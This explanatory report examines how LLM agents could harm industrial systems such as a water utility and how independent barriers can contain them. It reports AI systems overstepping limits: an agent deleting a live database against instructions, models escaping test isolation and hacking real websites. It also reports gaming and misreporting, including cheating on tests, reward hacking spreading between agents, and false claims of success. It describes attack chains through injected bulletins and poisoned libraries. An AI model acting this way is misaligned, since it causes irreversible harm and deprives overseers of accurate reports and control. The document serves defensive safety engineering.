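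Checking every tool call can still miss a harmful series of calls, since each one can be harmless on its own. Goel gives the example of an agent that reads a file, processes the content and writes out the result. All three steps are routine, but anyone who controls the file may be able to control what the agent writes.

As a physical example, suppose the water agent is allowed to silence a low-level alarm for up to four hours, because sensor tests would otherwise set it off. It is also allowed to postpone pumping until electricity is cheaper. Silencing the alarm is safe while the pumps keep the reservoir full, and postponing pumping is safe while the alarm works. If the agent does both when the reservoir is at 1.5 metres and the town's water use lowers it by 25 centimetres an hour, the level will be half a metre after four hours, below the 1-metre minimum, and no alarm will have appeared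 on the operator's screen. To prevent this, the permission check for the second call has to take account of the first.

### Harm without an attacker

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable its security updates, because updates cause reboots. Uptime would go up, but the system would become easier to break into. Researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent achieves the goal as written by means its owner never intended. In this case, the owner assumed the updates would continue and so didn't mention them in the agent's instructions.

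The water utility could have this problem if it told an agent to keep pumping costs down and avoid low-water alarms. The agent could do this by pumping more at night, but lowering the alarm threshold would cost less, and an agent with an operator's login can change it.

The uptime example is hypothetical, but agents have already caused real damage without an attacker directing them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no changes during a code freeze, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin had given the instruction only in the prompt, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Replit later began separating development databases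 from live ones.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites other cases of agents mistakenly deleting live databases or exposing hundreds of thousands of patient records. Stein attributes these cases to the agents having tools for irreversible actions. The model determines how likely a mistake is, but a mistake can delete a database only if the agent has a tool that can delete one.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For an infrastructure operator, the three-month delay matters more than the size of the damage, because the operator can't reverse an action it doesn't know about.

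The following month, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of an internal test and into the model repository Hugging Face, as SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reported. Forrester notes that no human directed them. They got out through one small exception in the test environment's isolation and took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's production database. This closely resembles the uptime example, because the models had a test to pass and stealing the answers was a way to pass it.

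Anthropic disclosed that month that its models had also attacked real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company. When the model couldn't reach its target, it found a real website with the same name and broke into it. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, apparently on the assumption that everything was simulated.

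That assumption may not explain much. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. The company called its models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models only tried to solve the exercise and in some cases tried to stop. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its own tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

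These were hacking exercises, so they are weak evidence of how often a pump-scheduling agent would break into other systems. Axios also reports Anthropic's claim that its guardrails would have blocked the behaviour. Still, the website case closely resembles an ordinary control-room error. The agent picked the wrong one of two systems with similar names, and it had the access to act on its choice. An agent could make the same mistake at a utility that has a "Pump 2" at each of six stations.

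None of these incidents moved industrial equipment, but this is only mildly reassuring because no public utility is known to have given an LLM agent the tools to do so.

### How common are tools that act?

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to measure what agents can do by counting their tools. The study covered 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank account. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with 81% of the labels.

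Only 36% of the published tools could take actions, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Among servers published by registered companies, that share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Finance is the main high-stakes exception. The number of public servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein also found tools for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones, although tools for high-stakes occupations mostly help with less critical tasks. Industrial tools share a category with healthcare, logistics and public safety tools, and that category makes up about 5% of tools and 1% of downloads.

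The trend is real, but the 65% is based on downloads, and a downloaded tool may never run. Download figures existed for only about a fifth of the servers. The study also assumed that each installation used every tool on the server equally, so someone who installs a browser tool only to read web pages still adds to the share of tools that act. It couldn't count private tools, and a waterworks is unlikely to publish the tool that sets its pumps. The figures therefore show a trend among software developers, but not whether it extends to control rooms.

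A tool that acts may still be supervised. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of the people deploying agents limited them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. That is a tight limit for writing code, but at a waterworks it could still let an agent change ten setpoints before anyone steps in.

### A laboratory test on industrial equipment

In October 2026 the American technology contractor Booz Allen reported a test in which AI models moved industrial equipment, as the testers intended. The models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems and adapted when blocked. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

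*Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) gives the same 16-minute figure for breaching the network and manipulating the equipment together. Whichever version is right, the whole attack took minutes.

Booz Allen sells products that defend against AI attackers, so it benefits from alarming results. An isolated laboratory also lacks the staff of a working plant, who might notice a pump starting by itself. The models were trying to cause these effects, so the test is evidence of their speed and ability, but not that an agent with a harmless job would do the same.

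An agent's abilities matter even when its job is harmless. A utility can no longer count on the obscurity of industrial equipment for protection if the agent's network connection reaches a controller. Engineers have sometimes assumed that a program built for office work wouldn't know what to do with one. The utility can't assume that every model would know, either. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Frenos asked ten models only to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also counted as frontier models succeeded in between 18% and 32%.

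A 16-minute attack also limits human supervision, because an operator who checks the agent's activity log once an hour would usually see the attack only after it had finished.

### Limiting what a tool call can do

The basic defence is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. If the water agent's login can only write two target levels, the agent can't lower an alarm limit, however it interprets its instructions. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that agents should never be able to change their own permissions, and that credentials for powerful actions should exist only while the agent needs them. Credentials that expired after five minutes would have been of little use to the attackers who stole credentials through Microsoft's Agent Framework, unless their malware was still running and could steal the replacements.

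Least privilege depends on narrow tools. Permission to set a reservoir's target level allows one kind of action, but an agent with a browser or a command line can act on whatever it can reach with them, so the utility has specifically approved few of the actions it can take. The drawback of narrow tools is that when a main bursts, the agent may correctly conclude that somebody should close a valve but be unable to close it.

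Read-only access isn't always safe. Sabin notes that unexpected traffic can disturb industrial systems, and that even a failed attack could interrupt them. An agent that queries an old PLC for water levels a hundred times a minute might have the same effect, even if it does so for a legitimate task. It can get the same readings from a copy of the historian, where its queries can't disturb a controller.

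An approved tool list limits which tools and versions the agent may call. It keeps out malicious tools from public registries and helps with tools the agent might write for itself. In Goel's experiment, such a list stopped unnecessary use of the command line, but completed tasks fell from seven in ten to six. The list does not control how the agent uses an approved tool, and both the alarm tool and the pumping tool in the earlier example would have been on it.

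With per-call authorisation, a separate program checks each call against current rules before the tool runs. This would stop the agent from starting pump 2 an hour after the control room withdrew its permission. The program can also check the state of the plant and block calls to postpone pumping while an alarm is silenced, but only if somebody has written a rule for that combination. The program must be set up so that calls are refused if it breaks down, which is tolerable here because the older automation can run the pumps without the agent. Each check adds a delay of a fraction of a second, which doesn't matter for a schedule that changes a few times a day.

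If each agent has its own identity and keys, the logs show which agent did what, and the utility can shut one out without stopping the rest. To prevent a confused deputy, the agent must also pass on the identity of whoever made the request and act with that person's rights, as Goel recommends for company assistants. The maintenance planner's request would then fail, because planners aren't allowed to change setpoints. The agent still needs some rights of its own for the nightly schedule, which it starts without a request from anyone. In Version A, the SCADA log names the operator who typed in the setpoints rather than the agent that proposed them. Unless the utility also stores the agent's proposal, an investigator may never learn where the numbers came from.

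The remaining option is to limit the agent to actions that someone can undo. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval before any logs are deleted. This approach can work very well in software. Lemkin, for example, recovered his database from a copy, although the agent had told him he couldn't.

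The tool can restore a reservoir's old target level in a second, but if the water has dropped by 2 metres in the meantime, the reservoir is missing 2,000 cubic metres. With the pumps delivering 500 cubic metres an hour and the town drawing 250, refilling it takes eight hours. A utility that labels the tool "reversible" because the setting can be changed back overlooks the time needed to replace the water.

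## How the three exposures combine and spread

Suppose a pump bulletin names a small decoding library that the manufacturer's new data files need. The water utility's agent can run code, so it installs the library. The library decodes the files correctly, but it also adds 2 metres to every reservoir reading before the reading enters the prompt. The agent concludes that the reservoir is full and postpones the night's pumping. In version B, it writes the new setpoints itself, and the town is short of water in the morning.

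A defence aimed at one exposure could easily miss this chain. The bulletin contains no dangerous request, so a filter may let it through. The sensor is accurate and signs its readings, and the agent makes the same tool call every night. A block on unapproved packages would have stopped the chain early, but if the utility lacks that block, its other defences may not stop the chain.

### What each pair adds

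| Pair | What the combination makes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | Code can change data that has already passed the checks | A library alters a signed, correctly timestamped reading |
| Text and code | Outside text can bring in code that no engineer chose | A bulletin names a package and the agent installs it |
| Data and tools | A false belief becomes an action | The agent sets a low target for a reservoir it believes is full |
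| Code and tools | Code can act without the model | Malware uses the agent's login to write setpoints |

Malware with the agent's login can act without deceiving the model, so training the model to resist hidden instructions doesn't protect against it.

A compromise can also lie dormant in the agent's memory between steps. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of attacks on agents, including 22 that attacked real agents and published their code or data. Most of the evidence in those 22 concerns single agents, with much less on long chains or groups of agents.

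The best measurements of combined failures come from simulated consumer apps. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 models everyday tasks involving email and payments, then added four hazards, one at a time and all together. The hazards were a request from someone with no authority over the task, an injected instruction, a temptation to change something in an unrelated app, and a tool error that left it unclear whether an action had gone through.

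The average success rate was 69.5% without hazards and 31.3% with all four. The drops caused by each hazard alone add up to 67.3 percentage points, but together the hazards lowered the rate by only 38.2, because they often broke the same tasks. However, up to 18.9% of the failures in the combined runs appeared in none of the matching runs with a single hazard, so testing one hazard at a time would have missed them. Agents also claimed success on unfinished work, or claimed actions they had never taken, in 61.4% of the combined runs, up from 27.4%.

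### A grid operator's assistant

The electricity-grid scenario of Thapa and colleagues, from the Australian national science agency CSIRO, shows how a combined failure could spread beyond one company. A transmission operator, which runs high-voltage lines, uses a vendor's AI assistant to investigate incidents and plan maintenance. The scenario then unfolds in five steps:

1. An attacker compromises something upstream of the assistant, such as a document source or a model update.
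2. While the grid is under stress, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, such as disconnecting a line, that looks like normal procedure.
3. A control-room operator, short of time and worn down by alarms, accepts it.
4. The action may not damage any equipment directly, but it changes protection settings or assumptions about which power plants will run. This puts more strain on neighbouring systems.
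5. Other tools repeat the error, which delays containment.

The assistant in this story only gives advice, like version A of the water agent. The human check fails because the operator has too little time and information to judge a plausible recommendation.

Thapa and colleagues use the scenario to illustrate five "risk dynamics", recurring ways AI changes the security of infrastructure. They sorted the literature under the same headings.

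| Risk dynamic | What it covers | In the scenario | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New abilities for attackers and defenders | AI helps the attacker tailor the manipulation | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | Ways in through data, models and suppliers | The attacker alters something the assistant depends on | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | Spread through shared models, data and automation | Neighbouring systems come under strain and other tools repeat the error | 23 |
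| Control authority | Who really determines the outcome | A hurried operator approves the action | 40 |
| Response capacity | The ability to detect, contain and recover | The vendor and the operator are unsure who is responsible | 35 |

The framework is useful because the usual labels each describe only part of this event. A security team might classify it as data poisoning and a safety team as operator error, but neither label covers how one false document strained several systems.

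The framework synthesizes literature and doesn't measure accident rates. The table counts publications, some more than once, so 157 sources on new capabilities don't show that this danger is seven times as common as spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on spread sparse. The scenario shows that a chain is conceivable, but not how often one would occur.

### An event tree for version B

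Engineers estimate the frequency of such chains with an event tree. They multiply how often something goes wrong by the probability that each later barrier fails to stop it. Suppose the harm is a burst main, caused by a schedule that runs too many pumps at once. The last barrier is the switch that cuts the pumps at 100 psi. These inputs are illustrative.

| Step | Probability | Times a year the chain gets this far |
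|---|---|---|
| A harmful input reaches the agent | – | 0.5 |
| The agent acts on it | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The tool permits the action | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The independent limit fails | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The result is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005 burst mains a year, or one in 2,000 years.

Now suppose the utility has replaced the pressure switch with a software limit that uses the same library as the agent. If that library is compromised, the limit may fail along with the agent. If the limit's failure probability is 0.3 instead of 0.01, the expected rate is 0.015 burst mains a year, or one in about 67 years. This is thirty times as often, although the agent is no worse. Across 100 such utilities, the expected number rises from one every 20 years to three every two years.

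The earlier steps can be linked too. A compromised library might change the setpoint after the model has chosen it and also disable the tool's permission check. Neither the model's good judgement nor the check would then prevent harm, so 0.2 and 0.5 would both become 1. If every harmful input were of this kind, the result would be 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 a year, or 300 times the original estimate. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct, but each one must be conditional on the failures before it.

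Nobody has data from a real utility to fill in this tree, so the totals shouldn't be taken as forecasts. An error in any input carries through to the result. The tree is more useful for comparing designs, because the thirtyfold difference between the two limits doesn't depend on how often harmful inputs arrive. It covers only the chain of events its author thought of. If the agent lets a reservoir run dry instead, the pressure switch is irrelevant and the last barrier is an operator who notices an alarm.

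### The beta factor

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several barriers fail at once for a shared reason. In a lecture on dependent failures, Zio (2025) gives the example of the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The plant had backup safety systems, but many of their cables ran close together, and the fire damaged them all.

The usual way to estimate this risk is with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. It is still the default in IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026).

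Suppose each of two barriers fails with probability p. Both fail if the shared cause strikes, which has probability βp, or if each fails separately for its own reasons, which has probability ((1 − β)p)². Ignoring the tiny overlap, the probability that both fail is:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

For p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both barriers fail is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081. This is about eleven times as likely as if the barriers were independent, when the probability would be 0.01² = 0.0001.

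| β | Probability that both fail (p = 0.01) | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 1× |
| 0.01 | 0.00020 | 2× |
| 0.05 | 0.00059 | 6× |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 11× |

At β = 0.1, adding a third barrier with the same shared cause of failure reduces the probability of total failure only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from that cause. Removing the shared cause, for example by giving one barrier its own sensor and power supply, reduces the probability far more.

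The standard gives β as 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics and 0.01 to 0.1 for field equipment, according to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for groups of components with a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Two AI agents that run on the same model and framework seem to be an obvious group. The NRC also warns that uncertain modelling can exaggerate the risk.

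### Models that make the same mistakes

A utility might try to make its agent safer by having a second model check the schedule. How much this helps depends on how often both models are wrong about the same schedule.

The problem is older than language models. In the 1980s the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately to the same specification. The versions failed together much more often than expected by chance, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Language models have more in common than those programmers did, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

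*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but a second good model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

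Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But models also fail together on questions with clear answers. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the maths problems. That was about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so a company that compares its models only two at a time can underestimate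 how often they all fail. The estimate is based on only 17 problems.

Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Repeated runs of the same model voted almost identically, so a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than a single run. Open models from different families were less alike, with an average correlation of about 0.6.

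Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, converted Kohli's result into a beta factor (β) of about 0.46, roughly ten times the top of the standard's range for programmable electronics. If two checkers each miss one fault in ten, they would both miss about one in 20 at that β, compared with one in 100 if they were independent. They call the figure indicative because Kohli's models judged sentences rather than auditing anything. Nobody has measured β for two models that check pump schedules.

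A second model from another company is therefore worth having, but the utility shouldn't count it as an independent barrier. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), combining models improves reliability by less than half as much as it would if the models failed independently. A second model also doesn't protect against a wrong input that both models share. If both read a reservoir level of 5 metres when the true level is 3, they will probably approve the same bad schedule. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) puts models that rely on the same faulty documents, measurements or tools in a single fault domain, whichever companies made them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) adds that the code that combines the models' votes is a single point of failure, however many agents vote.

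### One update, many operators

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its monitoring program on Windows computers around the world. The program ran deep inside the operating system, so when it misread the file, the whole computer crashed, often again at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, the update had affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some emergency call centres lost their systems.

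No attacker was involved. The file came from the genuine supplier through its normal channel, so checking its origin would not have helped. Some customers had set the program to stay a version or two behind, but that setting did not apply to configuration files. Many of the computers needed repair by hand, one at a time, so every affected company needed its technicians on the same day.

Those 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows computers. The disruption was widespread because large organisations that provide essential services had bought the same security product.

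AI agents could create similar dependencies through shared libraries, such as LiteLLM, and shared models. If 100 water utilities rent the same model, its supplier can change the model or its safety filters for all of them overnight. No shared AI model is publicly known to have failed in several control rooms at once.

Sharing also has advantages. A large supplier can find and fix a flaw for every customer in hours, which 100 small utilities with their own home-made systems could not do. The average utility might well have fewer failures with the shared product, but those failures would be more likely to hit many utilities at the same time.

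Identical agents can cause trouble even when none of them fails. Suppose each of the 100 utilities has 2 megawatts of pumps, and electricity gets cheap at ten in the evening. If all the agents start their pumps at that moment, demand jumps by 200 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. An operator who reviews one utility's schedule has no reason to reject it, because it is sensible on its own.

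### From one sector to another

Water pumps need electricity, many power stations need cooling water, and both industries need telephone and data networks. A failure in one system can therefore overload or disable another, which engineers call a cascading failure. Zio gives the example of the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada. Alarm software in an Ohio control room had stopped working without the operators noticing, so they didn't realise that their lines were failing. Power shifted onto other lines and overloaded them, and about 50 million people lost electricity.

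That event combined a software fault, missing information and a physical cascade without any AI involved. Thapa and colleagues suggest that agents could create new paths for such failures. A poisoned demand forecast could lead an automated system to schedule the wrong power plants. Protective relays would then disconnect overloaded lines, and the outage would spread to services that need power. They also warn that AI meant to protect equipment could amplify a disturbance if several such systems react to each other.

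People can sometimes interrupt a failure that takes hours to spread, but automated decisions might spread one across several companies before anyone understands the first alarm. This is a plausible inference from how these systems connect, but nobody has observed such a cascade.

### Agents that copy each other

Wrong behaviour can also spread between agents through the work they share. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's false statement is at first only bad information, leads to a wrong operation once the agent has tools, and spreads as misinformation once other agents rely on it.

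In November 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents also copy each other's cheating. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty automated test, which every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Cheating meant writing code just to pass the faulty test. In most conditions, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work.

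Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, and 2% of the rest did. One planted cheater was enough to start the spread, and 30% of the agents were cheating three rounds after an agent first copied the cheat.

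Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. The rejected code may have shown them a method that worked. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was already marked as accepted in the record.

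At a water utility, the shared record might be a log of approved schedules. Suppose an automatic check rejects any schedule that would trigger a low-level alarm, and the agent at one pumping station passes the check by lowering the alarm threshold. If the log lists that schedule as approved, agents at other stations might do the same. Removing bad examples from the log would make sense, although Vaid did not test whether it works.

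There are good reasons not to apply the percentages directly to control rooms. All the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on one small OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, every agent followed the rules again on the next problem. Cheating spread under these conditions, but the spread depends heavily on the model and may not last.

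### Perrow and his critics

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. In a complex system, small faults interact in ways that nobody planned for and operators can't see at the time. Tight coupling means that one step quickly leads to the next, with little slack to stop and think.

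Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it look closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the command to close, much as the reply "accepted" that the water agent receives means only that the software has stored a number. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow concluded that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds parts that can interact. For example, a second AI that checks the first adds its own prompt, libraries and supplier.

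Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a more hopeful answer. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company, which had few serious accidents even though their work was dangerous and tightly coupled. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly and encouraged people to report small errors. They also let whoever knew most about a problem take charge of it, so even a junior sailor on a carrier could halt a landing.

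Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. This should have been an ideal case for the Berkeley group, since the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Sagan still found a long series of near-accidents and mostly sided with Perrow. La Porte objected that Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any long safe record to luck. That's a fair complaint, but a safe record is also weak evidence about the risk of accidents expected only once in several decades.

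For AI agents, the Berkeley findings are more useful as a list of conditions to meet than as reassurance. High-reliability organisations depend on people who know their system very well and learn from its small failures. An operator can't know a language model that well, particularly if its supplier keeps changing it, and a small waterworks may have only one person on duty. One advantage of agents is that software can record every tool call, which preserves near misses that people might forget or hide.

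Perrow's argument applies more strongly to some services than to others. A power grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second, while a full reservoir gives a town hours to correct a mistake. But an agent can use up those hours in normal operation. At 5 metres, the utility's reservoir holds 16 hours of normal demand above its 1-metre minimum. The agent waits for cheaper electricity before refilling it, so by ten in the evening the level has fallen to 1.5 metres and only two hours are left.

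## Barriers between the agent and the physical process

A barrier is any technical or human check that can stop a wrong decision from causing physical harm. The water utility's pressure switch and the operator who reads the schedule in version A are both barriers. In version B, a bad setpoint reaches the PLCs within seconds, but any barriers after the PLCs can still keep it from bursting a main. The table lists barriers in order, starting with those closest to the equipment.

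| Barrier | What it stops | What it misses | What it must not share with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instrumented system | A measured limit being crossed, for any reason | Harm for which nobody set a limit | Sensors, controllers, network |
| Hard limits in the controller | Values outside a fixed range | A permitted value at the wrong time | A login that can change the limits |
| Action checker | Plans that would break a limit later | False readings, an outdated model of the plant | Sensors, libraries, language model |
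| Network separation | Commands and stolen logins from outside | Bad advice that a person carries in | A permanently open connection |
| Human approval | Plans that make no sense to someone who knows the plant | Plausible mistakes, above all rare ones | The agent's summary as the only source |
| Fallback | Further wrong commands after the agent stops | Harm already under way | Servers, network, the agent's last setpoints |

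### The safety instrumented system

In a safety instrumented system, engineers often install three sensors and have the system follow any two that agree, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. They also choose a valve or breaker that moves to its safe position if the power fails. The utility's pressure switch is much simpler. A technician sets its limit with a screw, so software cannot change the limit.

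The switch works whether the cause is malware, a false reading or a hidden instruction, but only while it stays separate from the control system. Canadian nuclear regulation requires safety systems to be completely separate from a plant's control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, and other countries have similar rules. CISA and its partners advise that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

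In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through the plant's network. Their malware, known as Triton, could reprogram the controllers. A physical key switch should have prevented this, but somebody had left it in the programming position. The staff discovered the attack after a mistake by the attackers caused the controllers to shut the plant down. An AI agent with access to the same network would also have had the opportunity to reprogram the controllers.

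A separate system can also be broken for years without anybody noticing, because it does nothing on a normal day. In December 2005, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but its installers had not fitted the padlock needed to keep it in working position. The tank overflowed, and the explosion injured more than 40 people. Staff have to test such a switch regularly by making it trip.

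Installing two identical safety controllers gives only partial protection, because both can share the same software fault. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a design for AI agents in high-stakes engineering, describes such shared faults as the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear plants. The established defence is to build the controllers differently.

A shutdown also has to be safe in itself. Stopping the pumps protects the pipes, but the town runs out of water if the pumps stay off. A shutdown also can't refill an emptying reservoir whose pump should have started hours earlier, so the utility needs barriers that act before the water reaches a limit.

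### Hard limits in the controller

The PLC can reject some commands. For example, its program could accept target levels for reservoir 1 only between 2 and 5 metres and start each pump at most four times an hour. The false bulletin that allowed ten starts an hour would then do no damage, even if the agent believed it.

Controllers often replace an excessive value with the nearest permitted one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call this clamping in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. If the agent asked for 9 metres, the PLC would set the 5-metre maximum. For an agent, refusing the command and raising an alarm seems better. A request for 9 metres in a reservoir with 6-metre walls means something has gone wrong, and clamping would still carry out most of the request without alerting anyone.

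The limits have to be in the PLC rather than in the agent's orchestration code, where a compromised library could remove them. The agent's account must not have permission to change them. Engineers still need a way to change them, preferably with a physical key at the PLC cabinet.

Hard limits do not block harmful commands that fall within the permitted range. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to keep the reservoirs half empty, it sets a target of 3 metres, which the PLC accepts every time because it is within the limits.

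### A checker for each proposed action

A checker works out where a plan would lead before the plan starts. It is a small program between the agent and the controllers, and it contains no language model. For the risk of overflow, it works like this:

1. Read the current level from a sensor the agent cannot alter, and add the largest error the sensor can have.
2. Calculate the highest level the proposed action could cause if everything uncertain turned out badly.
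3. If that level is within the limit, pass the action to the controller.
4. If it isn't, refuse the action and hand over to a simple, trusted controller.
5. Repeat before the next action.

Take the utility's second reservoir, which has a surface of 2,500 square metres. The pumps deliver at most 500 cubic metres an hour, so the level can rise by at most 0.2 metres an hour, and only if nobody in town uses any water. The sensor reads 4.0 metres and can be wrong by 0.1. The limit is 5.0 metres. For T hours of pumping, the worst case is:

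4.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 × T

| Proposal | Worst case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pump for 4 hours | 4.0 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 4.9 m | Pass |
| Pump for 6 hours | 4.0 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 5.3 m | Refuse |

The trusted controller here is the utility's older automation, which stops the pumps at a fixed level. It wastes money by ignoring electricity prices, but an engineer can read its whole program in an afternoon.

This arrangement, which engineers call the Simplex architecture, predates language models. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, credits it to the computer scientist Lui Sha, whose 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was first used to let engineers test complex new controllers on dangerous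 equipment and update them while the equipment was running. Using an LLM agent to control such equipment is a more extreme case of the same problem.

The classic Simplex test is less strict than the one in the table. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), it checks whether any unsafe state is reachable if the complex controller runs for one more interval and the simple controller then takes over. If none is, the complex controller runs for that interval and the test repeats.

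With one-hour intervals, this changes the outcome of the six-hour plan. The checker approves the first hour because the level can reach at most 4.3 metres, and the trusted controller could then stop the pumps. On an ordinary night, the town draws 250 cubic metres an hour from the reservoir, and the level rises by only 0.1 metres an hour. The sensor reads 4.5 metres at the start of the sixth hour, and the level can reach at most 4.8 by the end of it, so the agent can pump for all six hours. If nobody draws any water, the checker stops the pumping after four hours, when the sensor reads 4.8 metres, because another hour could bring the level to 5.1.

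The hourly version therefore allows more useful work, but it requires the checker to run every hour and the simple controller to be able to stop the pumps. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the checker crashes, the pumps should stop or switch to the older automation rather than continue with the last plan.

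A system can also be within its limits when no available action can keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop in time. Reservoir 1, which has a surface of 1,000 square metres, is in the same position if its level is 1.2 metres on a hot day while one of the two pumps is out for repair. The town draws 350 cubic metres an hour and the remaining pump delivers 250, so the level falls by 10 centimetres an hour even with the pump at full capacity. It will pass the 1-metre minimum in two hours whatever anyone does with the pump. The checker has to refuse the plan that leads to this state, so it needs data on which pumps work.

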